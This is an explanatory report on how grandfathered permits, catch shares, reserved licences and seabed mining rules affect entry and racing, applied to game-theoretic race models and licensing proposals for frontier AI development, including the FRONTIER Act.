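New York's taxi trade combined free rights with licences that never expired. In 1937 the city limited the number of cabs and gave the permits, called medallions, to cabs already working. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) lists this among many such cases. Holders could also sell their medallions. A medallion that first cost $10 sold for more than $1 million by 2014, and a newcomer paid that money to the previous holder instead of the city. The price collapsed after Uber and similar companies, whose drivers did not need medallions, brought serious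 competition.

A high price shows that permits are scarce, but it doesn't prove that newcomers can't compete. An owner who keeps a $1 million medallion gives up the chance to sell it, so using it costs the owner as much as it costs a buyer. The buyer's disadvantage is having to raise the money first. A holder who profits from keeping rivals out, like the quarry owner in the previous section, may also refuse to sell.

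Approval costs can exclude small firms even when the number of licences is unlimited. A $5 million approval cost is 1% of a year's sales for a company that sells $500 million worth of goods, but half the sales of one that sells $10 million worth. Stephen Ryan found in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012) that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act sharply raised the cost of entering the American cement industry. Buyers and producers together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion as a result. Existing firms, however, gained more from facing fewer new competitors than they paid to comply.

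| Route | Sign to look for | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Free rights for existing users | A high resale price for rights that cost the first holders little | The price also rises when the resource becomes more valuable |
| Licences with no end date | The same holders year after year, with few sales | The holders may be the best at the work |
| Fixed approval costs | Fewer new firms after the rule, especially small ones | Entry also falls when demand does |

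Any of these routes can raise concentration, the share of an industry that the largest firms hold. Concentration can also rise because large firms are cheaper to run, so a before-and-after comparison with a similar industry is better evidence that permits shut out newcomers than concentration alone.

### How catch shares slowed the race to fish

Fisheries offer the most evidence, because many moved from open competition to individual rights within a few decades. Haddock explained that crews still race one another under a total catch limit, because the regulator closes the season once the fleet has caught the permitted amount. By the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut fleet was catching most of its annual limit in two or three openings of about 24 hours each.

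A catch share gives its holder a fixed percentage of the total catch limit. If the limit is 50 million pounds, a holder with 0.1% may catch 50,000 pounds at any time in the season, and faster fishers cannot take any of it. Alaska introduced shares for halibut in 1995, and the season lengthened to about eight months.

One fishery could be a special case, so Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, matched each of 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar one that had not, and compared them before and after the change. If a season grew from three months to seven after shares began, while the matched fishery's season grew from three to four, the estimated effect of the shares would be three months. They pooled all the fisheries and also combined separate estimates for each pair, and found strong evidence that shares lengthened seasons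 on average.

NOAA Sea Grant's *Research highlight* (2017) notes that some fisheries where boats catch several species did not follow the average pattern. This makes sense because a crew that no longer has to race for one species may still arrange its year around a race for another.

Slower fishing also made crews more careful. Lisa Pfeiffer and Trevor Gratz tested this on the American West Coast in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety* (2016). After one fishery adopted catch shares, the rate of fishing on days with high winds fell by 79%. The crews stayed in port voluntarily, because waiting for better weather no longer meant losing their catch.

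### Fewer boats and expensive quota

A race to fish draws in far more boats than the catch requires, so when tradable shares end the race, some owners sell their shares and leave. The surf clam fishery off the American mid-Atlantic coast adopted tradable shares in 1990, and the number of boats fell from 128 to 59 within two years. Much of this decline was a benefit of the policy, but consolidation becomes a problem for competition if a few companies end up controlling the quota or the price they pay crews.

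Alaska tried to limit consolidation in its halibut fishery. Nobody may hold more than a small percentage of the quota, and most people who have bought quota since the program began must be on board when the boat catches the fish. The number of quota holders fell from about 4,800 people and companies at the start to fewer than 3,000 twenty years later, but it might have fallen much further without these limits.

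Newcomers have to buy or lease what the first holders received free. Suppose halibut sells for $6 a pound and costs $2 to catch, including the crew's wages. Quota that lets its holder catch one pound every year is then worth $4 a year, and at an interest rate of 8% it would sell for $50. A newcomer who wanted to catch 20,000 pounds a year would need $1 million for quota, in addition to the cost of a boat.

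Leasing avoids that cost but leaves the newcomer with little profit. In the example, competition for quota would push the annual lease fee towards $4, or two-thirds of the value of the fish. Evelyn Pinkerton and Danielle Edwards reported similar fees in British Columbia's halibut fishery in 2009, when owners leased out most of the quota. Owners collect the rent through such fees even if they aren't overcharging, and a skipper who pays them will struggle to save enough to buy quota.

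The first allocation often excludes people who have spent years in the industry. Alaska gave halibut and sablefish quota to people who owned or leased boats, but not to their crews. In *Allocation and Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Nash cites a New England deckhand who had worked on a fishing boat for 11 years and hoped to buy his own. The deckhand opposed tradable quotas, saying, "I don't want the door shut on me."

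### The race to build a record

Grandfathering can also cause a race of its own, because firms that expect it, like the gold diggers on the creek, use more now to earn a larger share later. Nash applies this argument to natural resources, and Costello and Grainger express it in a simple model. Suppose a firm earns a profit of π(q) from catching q tonnes of fish this year. Each tonne will also bring it *a* tonnes of future quota, and each of those is worth *p* today. Without the promise of quota, the firm stops when another tonne would add nothing to its profit. With the promise, it continues until

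π′(q) + ap = 0,

where π′(q) is the profit on one more tonne. Because *ap* is positive, the firm fishes until the last tonne loses money. For example, a crew would spend $1,100 to catch a tonne that sells for $1,000 if the tonne also earned it quota worth $300.

In the 1990s the British government shared out much of the national fishing quota according to landings over the previous three years, so skippers had to keep landing fish to protect their records. Some declared fish they had never caught, known as "paper fish". In 1999 the government removed the incentive by fixing each boat's share permanently, based on its landings from 1994 to 1996. But permanent shares became valuable property that large companies could accumulate. In 2018 Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative unit, found that five families on the *Sunday Times* Rich List owned or controlled 29% of Britain's quota.

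The usual solution is to base shares on years that ended before anyone knew about the plan. To receive quota in Alaska, an owner or leaseholder needed a boat that had landed halibut or sablefish between 1988 and 1990, and the size of the share depended on landings between 1984 and 1990. The fishery council said a later cut-off would have encouraged new boats to enter and existing ones to fish harder. People who had entered since 1990 sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the cut-off in 1996, reasoning that a later date would have encouraged people to buy boats just to earn quota. The early date prevented a race, but it gave no quota to anyone who had started fishing in the four years before the programme began.

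Early cut-offs may also stop working once firms learn to expect them. Nash suggests that regulators vary the qualifying years unpredictably, while still rewarding useful activity. He acknowledges that wealthy firms could stay active in every year that might count, putting smaller firms at a disadvantage. Costello and Grainger add that regulators may have no reliable records of past use, and that they sometimes ignore the advice to use early cut-offs. The European Union announced its carbon market in 2001 and then based the first permits on emissions from 2001 to 2004, which gave companies a reason to pollute more during those years.

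Costello and Grainger estimated how much damage such a race could do by simulating a market for fishing rights on the high seas, using satellite data on 4,898 fishing firms. When the firms expected grandfathering, fish stocks and total economic benefit fell well below what they would have been without regulation. After the market began, the stock took years to recover to its unregulated level.

Costello and Grainger propose "reverse grandfathering", which gives more free rights to firms that use less of a resource before the market starts. In their simulation, it performed better than ordinary grandfathering or an auction because firms cut back in advance. However, the rights still go to existing firms. In a fishery, if newcomers could qualify, people with no intention of fishing would apply, since catching nothing would earn the most quota.

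A government that allocated computing permits according to past AI training runs would give developers who expected the plan an incentive to run larger training runs than they needed. An early cut-off date for counting past runs would exclude developers who started after it.

### Reserving rights for newcomers

Governments have tried to keep mobile telephone markets open by reserving some airwaves for new companies. Britain had four mobile operators in 2000, when it auctioned five licences for the next generation of services and reserved the largest for a newcomer. Nine newcomers entered the auction. The winner of the reserved licence, backed by the Hong Kong company Hutchison Whampoa, paid £4.4 billion and opened the Three network in 2003. Three competed independently until it merged with Vodafone's British business in 2025. The Netherlands also auctioned five licences in 2000, but it already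 had five operators and reserved none of the licences for newcomers. The existing operators won all five.

Canada reserved some airwaves for newcomers in 2008, with mixed results. The government barred the newcomers from selling them to the established networks for five years. Several new networks opened, but one, Mobilicity, ran out of money and sold itself to Rogers, the country's largest operator, in 2015. Shaw, a cable company, never opened a network with its reserved licences, which also went to Rogers. The most durable entrant was Videotron, which already sold cable television and internet service in Quebec.

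Three and Videotron had money and experience behind them and mainly lacked a licence. In the 1996 auction, American regulators reserved licences for companies that also lacked money and let them pay in instalments. The winners went bankrupt, including the largest, NextWave, which had bid $4.7 billion. A court fight over its licences lasted until 2003, and much of its spectrum sat unused in the meantime.

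A reserve or a discount also encourages large companies to bid through small ones. In an American auction that ended in 2015, two little-known companies, Northstar and SNR, bid $13.3 billion for licences and claimed $3.3 billion in small-business discounts. DISH, a satellite television company, owned 85% of each and provided most of their money. The Federal Communications Commission refused the discounts because it found DISH controlled both, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2022. The commission could detect the arrangement because it examined who financed and managed the bidders as well as who formally owned them.

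A cap on holdings applies to everybody, so the regulator does not have to decide who counts as new. From 1994 the commission limited how much mobile spectrum one company could hold in an area. It abolished the limit in 2003, and by the end of 2005 mergers had reduced the number of national networks from six to four. The timing suggests that the cap had been holding back mergers, although growing economies of scale also gave networks a reason to merge. A drawback of a cap is that it can stop an efficient company from expanding.

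Busy airports also reserve slots for newcomers, but with less success. At many European airports, an airline that uses a take-off or landing slot at least 80% of the time may keep it the following year. Officials put unused slots into a pool and offer half of them to new entrants. The best slots rarely reach the pool, and an airline stops counting as a new entrant once it holds more than a few. A newcomer can therefore start a route or two but can't build a schedule that competes with the largest airline's.

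Larger transfers have given newcomers a better chance. When American Airlines and US Airways merged in 2013, the Justice Department made them give up 52 pairs of slots at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. Southwest, JetBlue and Virgin America acquired the slots in bundles, which let them add many flights at once.

An expiry date should also make room for newcomers, but only if the government is willing to let existing holders lose their permits. American mobile licences last for a fixed term, but a holder that has provided adequate service can expect renewal. The Faroe Islands decided in 2007 that every fishing licence would end in 2018, which gave companies ten years to prepare and to lobby. When the licences ended, existing companies kept most of the fishing rights and the government auctioned only a part. A new government abolished the auctions after an election in 2019.

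### One seabed and two licensing authorities

International seabed law has an unusual reserve for latecomers. The Pacific floor beyond any country's waters holds lumps of rock called nodules, which contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes these minerals the common heritage of humankind, and the International Seabed Authority (ISA) decides who may explore for them.

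When a company sponsored by a rich country applies for a nodule site, it must propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The ISA gives the company one part and reserves the other for developing countries or for its own mining arm, the Enterprise. Because the ISA chooses which part to keep, the company has no reason to make one worse than the other. Developing countries also benefit from the company's surveys, which would be expensive for them to carry out.

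The reserve brought in developing countries, but mostly as partners. Nauru and Tonga sponsor NORI and TOML, two subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company (TMC) that hold exploration contracts in reserved areas. Nauru could hardly have paid for a mine itself, so the partnership may have been its only way to take part. Still, a Canadian company gained access to areas meant for poorer countries, much as DISH sought discounts meant for small businesses. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), ISA delegates were still discussing what "effective control" of a contractor means.

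Contractors may explore but not yet mine, because the ISA has not finished the mining rules it began writing in 2014. The bulletin reports that many contractors have spent much less than they planned and blame the missing rules. The ISA does require contractors to give up parts of their contract areas. In July 2026 it recorded that a German agency had surrendered 75% of one area and South Korea a third of another.

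TMC then turned to the United States, which has never joined the convention. A 1980 American law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license companies to mine in international waters. The law does not require a second site for developing countries, and it restores a first-come rule by giving priority to the first applicant to file a substantially complete application. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) explains that the law's legality under international law is disputed.

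In March 2025 TMC's American subsidiary announced that it would apply to NOAA, and the head of the ISA warned that mining without the ISA's approval would violate international law. A month later President Trump ordered federal agencies to make seabed mining easier. Until January 2026 companies needed an exploration licence before they could apply for a mining permit, but NOAA then let them apply for both together. TMC applied for both in March, and in August NOAA confirmed that the application contained all the required information (*Deep Seabed Mining*, 2026). TMC's ISA contracts already cover much of the area it wants from the United States.

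The ISA began an inquiry in July 2025 into whether TMC's subsidiaries were breaking those contracts. The subsidiaries took the ISA to an international tribunal in June 2026, complaining that the process was unfair. The tribunal ruled in July that the inquiry could continue if the ISA respected their right to due process. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that this order did not settle the main dispute. Later that month the ISA extended NORI's contract for another five years after finding that the company met the renewal criteria.

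Greenpeace called the extension a dangerous precedent. Nauru's government said its priority was to protect its role as a sponsoring state, according to PINA, a Pacific news organisation. The ISA had few options, because cancelling the contract before the inquiry ended would have invited another legal challenge and might have left TMC with even less reason to follow the ISA's rules. But the extension let TMC keep its exclusive rights under one authority while it sought permission from another.

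Other companies are taking the American route. Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, reports that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. passed NOAA's test of substantial compliance in June. A reserve for newcomers is hard to maintain if applicants can get the same resource from an authority that does not require one. AI developers could have even more choice of authority, since a training run, unlike a field of nodules, can move to another country.

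An American permit might still be worth less than an ISA one, because other countries may refuse to recognise it. Conservation groups have also sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from TMC without publishing the supporting documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November 2026, TMC said it expected NOAA to decide on the combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

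## How far does frontier AI development resemble an open-access resource?

In the United States and Europe, anyone with enough chips, money and skill may train a frontier AI model, much as anyone with a pan and a shovel could dig for gold in California in 1849. AI developers do not use up knowledge about how to build AI as miners use up gold, but they can use up safety, because every hurried training run adds to a risk that other people share.

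### Patents as mining claims

Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, argued that a patent works much like a mineral claim in the American West. Economists usually saw a patent as a reward for an invention, but Kitch thought it also gave one firm control over a "prospect", an opportunity to develop a known technical possibility.

Mining claims closely resemble patents. A prospector could claim ground before knowing whether it would be profitable, and an inventor can patent a device that barely works. Carlson's photocopying process was ready to patent in 1937, but no commercial product appeared until 1950. Miners and inventors who are narrowly beaten to a claim get nothing, however much they have spent. The winners must define the boundaries of what they claim, and they may sell it. But a miner had to work a claim every year to keep it, while a patent expires after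 a fixed term.

Kitch pointed out that although information does not run out, the money and skill needed to develop it are scarce. Without exclusive rights, several firms may use them to develop the same idea. Secrecy makes this duplication worse. A fishing crew can see how many other boats are out, but a firm can investigate an idea and fail without other firms finding out, so the next firm repeats the failure. A patent holder can prevent such duplication, because other firms will want an agreement with the holder before they invest in improving the invention.

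Merges and Nelson, in *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope*, replied in 1990 that the greater danger was "underfishing". Nobody knows in advance which improvements are possible, and different people see different opportunities. A single patent holder will pursue some and neglect others, and has less reason to make an effort when no rival is catching up. They had found no case in which the holder of a broad patent used tailored licences to coordinate other firms' research.

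After a court upheld Edison's light bulb patent in 1891, his company's market share rose from 40% to 75%, and the number of firms entering the industry fell from 26 in 1892 to 8 in 1894. In England, where the Edison company had a patent monopoly from 1886 to 1893, improvement of the filament almost stopped. The Wright brothers' patent led to litigation that held back American aircraft design until the Secretary of the Navy insisted on shared licences during the First World War.

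Merges and Nelson admit that their cases may not be typical, and there is some evidence for Kitch's idea of an owner who develops the prospect. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found that the winners of patent races do more follow-on innovation, although their finding does not show what the whole industry would have produced without the patent.

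Merges and Nelson openly assume that faster innovation is better, and for AI this assumption is the most important part of the reply. If hurried AI development is dangerous, some of the delay they complain about becomes an advantage. But Edison's patent slowed good ideas along with bad ones. An exclusive right to train frontier models could similarly slow safety research, and would leave fewer teams to notice a mistake.

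*Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents* (Duffy, 2004) offers a reason for the law to let inventors race. Because patents expire, a firm that obtains one five years earlier also loses it five years earlier, and the public gets free use of the invention sooner. Duffy compares this race to competition for an exclusive franchise. The public benefit depends on the right expiring, so an AI licence that renewed automatically would not provide it.

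### What AI developers race for

No office awards the AI frontier to a single company, so developers compete for several things at once, including customers and the resources to keep going. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that data, talent and network effects favour whoever is ahead, and that a firm that cannot raise money for computing power may become obsolete. Its example is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and twice changed its structure to raise more capital.

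Competition for staff can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible as long as skilled researchers are scarce and care about safety.

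The most valuable prize may be AI that helps to build the next model. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build new models. A lead in automated research could grow by itself, whereas a lead in customers is easy to lose because they can switch when a better model appears. In the terms Lueck used for bison, today's customers are a flow that companies capture month by month, while a lead that nobody could overturn would be a stock. The more developers believe such a lead is possible, the more they will sacrifice to win it.

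### Racing and restraint in 2026

The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As in the timing model for the plot of land, closely matched competitors have the most reason to race. The small gap also means that no company has yet turned a lead into permanent control. Release intervals are harder to interpret, because a company can release models often without cutting its tests short, and can race on models it does not release.

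Many employees of frontier AI companies think the pace of development is a problem. In July 2026 more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the request. The signatories would probably not have asked for government help if they thought their employers could easily slow down alone.

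Amodei's September essay called for slower progress in AI capabilities and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon supported him. The paper also mentions critics' reply that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. The head of a leading company may sincerely fear an accident and still profit from a rule that holds competitors back, so these statements are weak evidence of how the companies would behave.

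Developers' actions are better evidence than their statements. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. The six-week delay is a real sacrifice because the typical frontier run gets about 20% larger in that time, at the fivefold yearly growth in training computation that Epoch AI estimates.

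The delay shows that a leading developer can slow down without an agreement, at least briefly. But it is a single case, and protecting a model from theft also serves Anthropic's own interests. The delay does not show what the company would do if a rival were pulling ahead.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two equal firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses whether to train its model carefully or in a hurry. A hurried firm always beats a careful one, and two firms that make the same choice have equal chances. The winner's training run has a 2% risk of causing a disaster if the firm was careful and a 10% risk if it hurried. A disaster costs each firm 100, whoever caused it, and costs society 2,000 in total, including the firms' losses.

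If both firms are careful, each can expect 48, which is half the prize (50) minus a 2% risk of losing 100 (2). If both hurry, the risk rises to 10% and each can expect 40. If only one hurries, it wins the whole prize and can expect 90, while its careful rival wins nothing and can expect to lose 10, because it bears the same 10% risk.

| One firm's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
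|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 48 | −10 |
| Firm hurries | 90 | 40 |

Each firm does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 40 each, when they would have got 48 each if both had been careful. Society loses much more. With careful firms, the expected social value is the prize of 100 minus 2% of 2,000, or 60. With hurried firms it is 100 minus 200, or −100, so society would be better off if neither firm had trained a model.

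Hurrying would still be the better choice even if it raised a firm's chance of beating a careful rival from 50% to only 55%. The size of the firms' own losses matters more. If each firm lost more than 625 in a disaster, instead of 100, a firm facing a careful rival would be careful too. It would still hurry against a rival that hurried, because its own caution could not prevent the other firm's disaster. The firms would then have a problem of trust, since each would be careful if it expected the other to be.

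In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), infer that each company would slow down only if its rivals did. But such answers fit both versions of the game, because the firms prefer joint caution in each. If losses are small, firms will cheat on an agreement unless someone penalises them, whereas if losses are large enough, reliable information about what rivals are doing may be enough to sustain it.

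### What the race models disagree about

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses any safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus *s*, so safety slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

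The simplest case is one in which *n* teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain per unit of safety is *se*/μ. The cost is 1/*n*, because the team wins one time in *n* and its lower safety matters only then. Teams keep reducing safety until the two are equal, which gives

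*s* = μ/(*en*),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ at 1.5 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. Five teams choose 0.3, and the risk is 70%. The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to all three of their assumptions about information.

| Risk of disaster when μ = 1.5 | Teams know nobody's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all abilities |
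|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More teams and more enmity between them generally make an AI race more dangerous. However, more teams don't make it more dangerous when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case, weak teams take the most risks, and they are less likely to win against many competitors.

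Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is safest in their model. A team that knows a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) partly reversed this result by adding luck, so that the team with the higher score does not always win. They found that a race is safer when all sides know one another's abilities than when each knows only its own, unless small leads are nearly decisive. Rivals who learn that they are far apart in ability compete less, and this usually outweighs the extra risk that evenly matched rivals take.

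*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger from getting ahead of safety is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they may either race or keep pace with safety, and when the danger is high, racing is no longer stable. A delay in seeing what a rival has built makes restraint harder, since the rival can gain a large lead before the other firm responds. Armstrong and colleagues studied what teams know about each other's ability, while this result is about whether a firm can catch a rival breaking a commitment. A regulator could therefore check that every developer is respecting a limit without publishing how close each is to the next breakthrough.

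Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up development. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Three racing developers finish this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power each uses for improving capabilities would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose other values to fit them, so the model is not independent evidence that development is this fast or this dangerous.

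Its comparisons between policies are more useful. Each developer races harder when there are more of them, and one developer's restraint achieves much less than a limit that binds them all. That limit also reduces risk while keeping all three developers, so a regulator doesn't have to choose between a dangerous race and a monopoly.

People who fall behind may take the most risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. An experimental game differs greatly from decision-making in a company, but the result suggests that licensing rules could encourage unsafe development if they leave a firm just short of a licence and let it catch up by hurrying.

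### Where the comparison with mining breaks

A sole owner would prevent overcrowding at the gold creek, but using knowledge does not exhaust it, so a sole AI developer would not preserve any. This weakens the case for giving one company control. Chips and electricity are scarce, but developers already have to buy them from their owners. The lesson about haste still applies, and so does the case for a filing window, because developers spend money and cut corners to be first.

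A miner who owns a vein can keep its ore, but an AI developer may lose much of its advantage to copying. Rivals can steal a model or "distil" it by training their own model on its answers, which makes being first less valuable. In Gan's model, developers that all published their discoveries immediately would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, because nobody could get ahead. Gan notes that real publication is slower and less complete, and that it also helps foreign rivals. Vague boundaries would still lead to disputes, as they did on the Comstock Lode, so a regulator would have to decide whether a developer needs a licence to distil a model that somebody else had a licence to train.

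AI accidents could harm people outside the race, as the skipped precaution on the plot of land could, and ending the race would not make developers take account of that harm. In the two-firm game, a firm with no rival would lose 8 by hurrying, so it would pay only up to 8 for careful training that is worth 160 to society. Making the firm pay for all the damage would correct its incentives in principle, but a bill of 2,000 is twenty times the prize, and the firm might go bankrupt. Any method of allocation, including an auction, therefore also needs safety checks.

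Unlike a mining claim, which covers the same ground every year, a licence for a fixed amount of computation soon falls behind the AI frontier. Kitch rejected auctions for inventions because officials would have to define things that did not yet exist. Abramowicz's *Patent Auctions* suggests auctioning rights to whole fields of invention instead, but officials would still have to judge when to hold the auction. The moving frontier strengthens the case for licences that expire. It also makes speculation less of a concern than in mining, because a licence for a fixed amount of computation loses value while it sits unused. Strict deadlines for using a licence are therefore harder to justify.

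Finally, a country can control who mines its land, but it cannot stop a developer abroad from training a similar model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies two countries that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If both think losing control would be bad enough, each will pause out of self-interest. If they worry more about losing the race, both will race, especially when evenly matched. Between these two cases, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

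A national licensing system could still slow the race among companies within its borders. The AI Futures Project argues that it would slow Chinese developers too, because the American models they could distil or steal would be less advanced. That effect depends on how much they rely on copying and would shrink as they caught up. Strict rules could also drive developers abroad, a weakness that seabed licensing shares.

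## Which licences for frontier AI exist or have been proposed, and whom would they favour?

In December 2026 a developer can train a frontier model in the United States, the European Union or China without a licence. Releasing one is harder in China, which requires approval before a company offers a model to the public, and in the United States, where the government has begun to clear some releases case by case, although no statute requires it to. Bills before Congress would add registration, audits and a power to stop a training run. None of these arrangements limits the number of developers, so any protection they give the leading companies comes from costs, delays and those companies' influence over the rules.

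### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, called for safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show regulators what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, such as licensing. The paper said licences could cover deployment and perhaps development, and acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator.

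That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for a law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. Companies would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) worked out such a scheme in more detail, borrowing from how American regulators approve drugs and aircraft. Developers of the largest models would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment. Before training, the regulator can judge only the developer's plans and safeguards. It can test the model before deployment, but by then the developer has paid for the training and may already be using the model internally. Salvador listed reliable testing among the problems still to be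 solved.

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a narrower bill in 2025, S. 2938, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by Congress Docket. The bill would bar anyone from deploying such a model without complying with a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to take part in the tests, but the bill set no standard for models to meet. It left that kind of decision for later, requiring the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

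### How Washington came to approve releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that led to a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most capable models. The order included a clause stating that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

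Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, which forced the company to withdraw both from public use. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said that officials had asked for the limited launch, and Altman publicly called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it.

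The Center, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that none of these steps alone creates a licensing system but argues that together they do. A company that has just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market will find it hard to refuse a request. The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary and that the June order rules out licensing. OpenAI's account partly supports this, since it described a request, not an order. The Center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

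How the approvals work matters more than the dispute over the word. OpenAI wanted an open launch, held back because officials asked it to, and launched broadly once they agreed, so the government approved the release of at least that model. But one approval and one restriction within a month are too few to show what the government now expects of every developer, and neither concerned permission to train.

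An ordinary licence comes with a published standard and a decision that the applicant can challenge. When the framework is unpublished, a developer cannot tell in advance what will satisfy officials, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike. India's coal committee likewise left no record of why it preferred one applicant to another. Such a system favours companies on good terms with the government. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over being designated a "supply chain risk". The Center warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing that of a competitor in which he had invested, although it offers no evidence that this has happened. Anthropic was not shut out for good, and it released a newer version of Fable in November.

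### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed bill in Congress would replace this discretion with written rules. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of any lower tiers.

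| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit |
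| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The registration rule requires large developers to register but does not test whether they are fit to train models. As with a licence, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file and a paid fee. The statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and some contacts, and the bill gives officials no ground for refusing it. A company that never filed would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small beside $1 billion of spending.

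Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers, which must be independent of the AI industry and have an adequate plan for assessing developers. A verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The verifier could recommend changes but could not halt a training run. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

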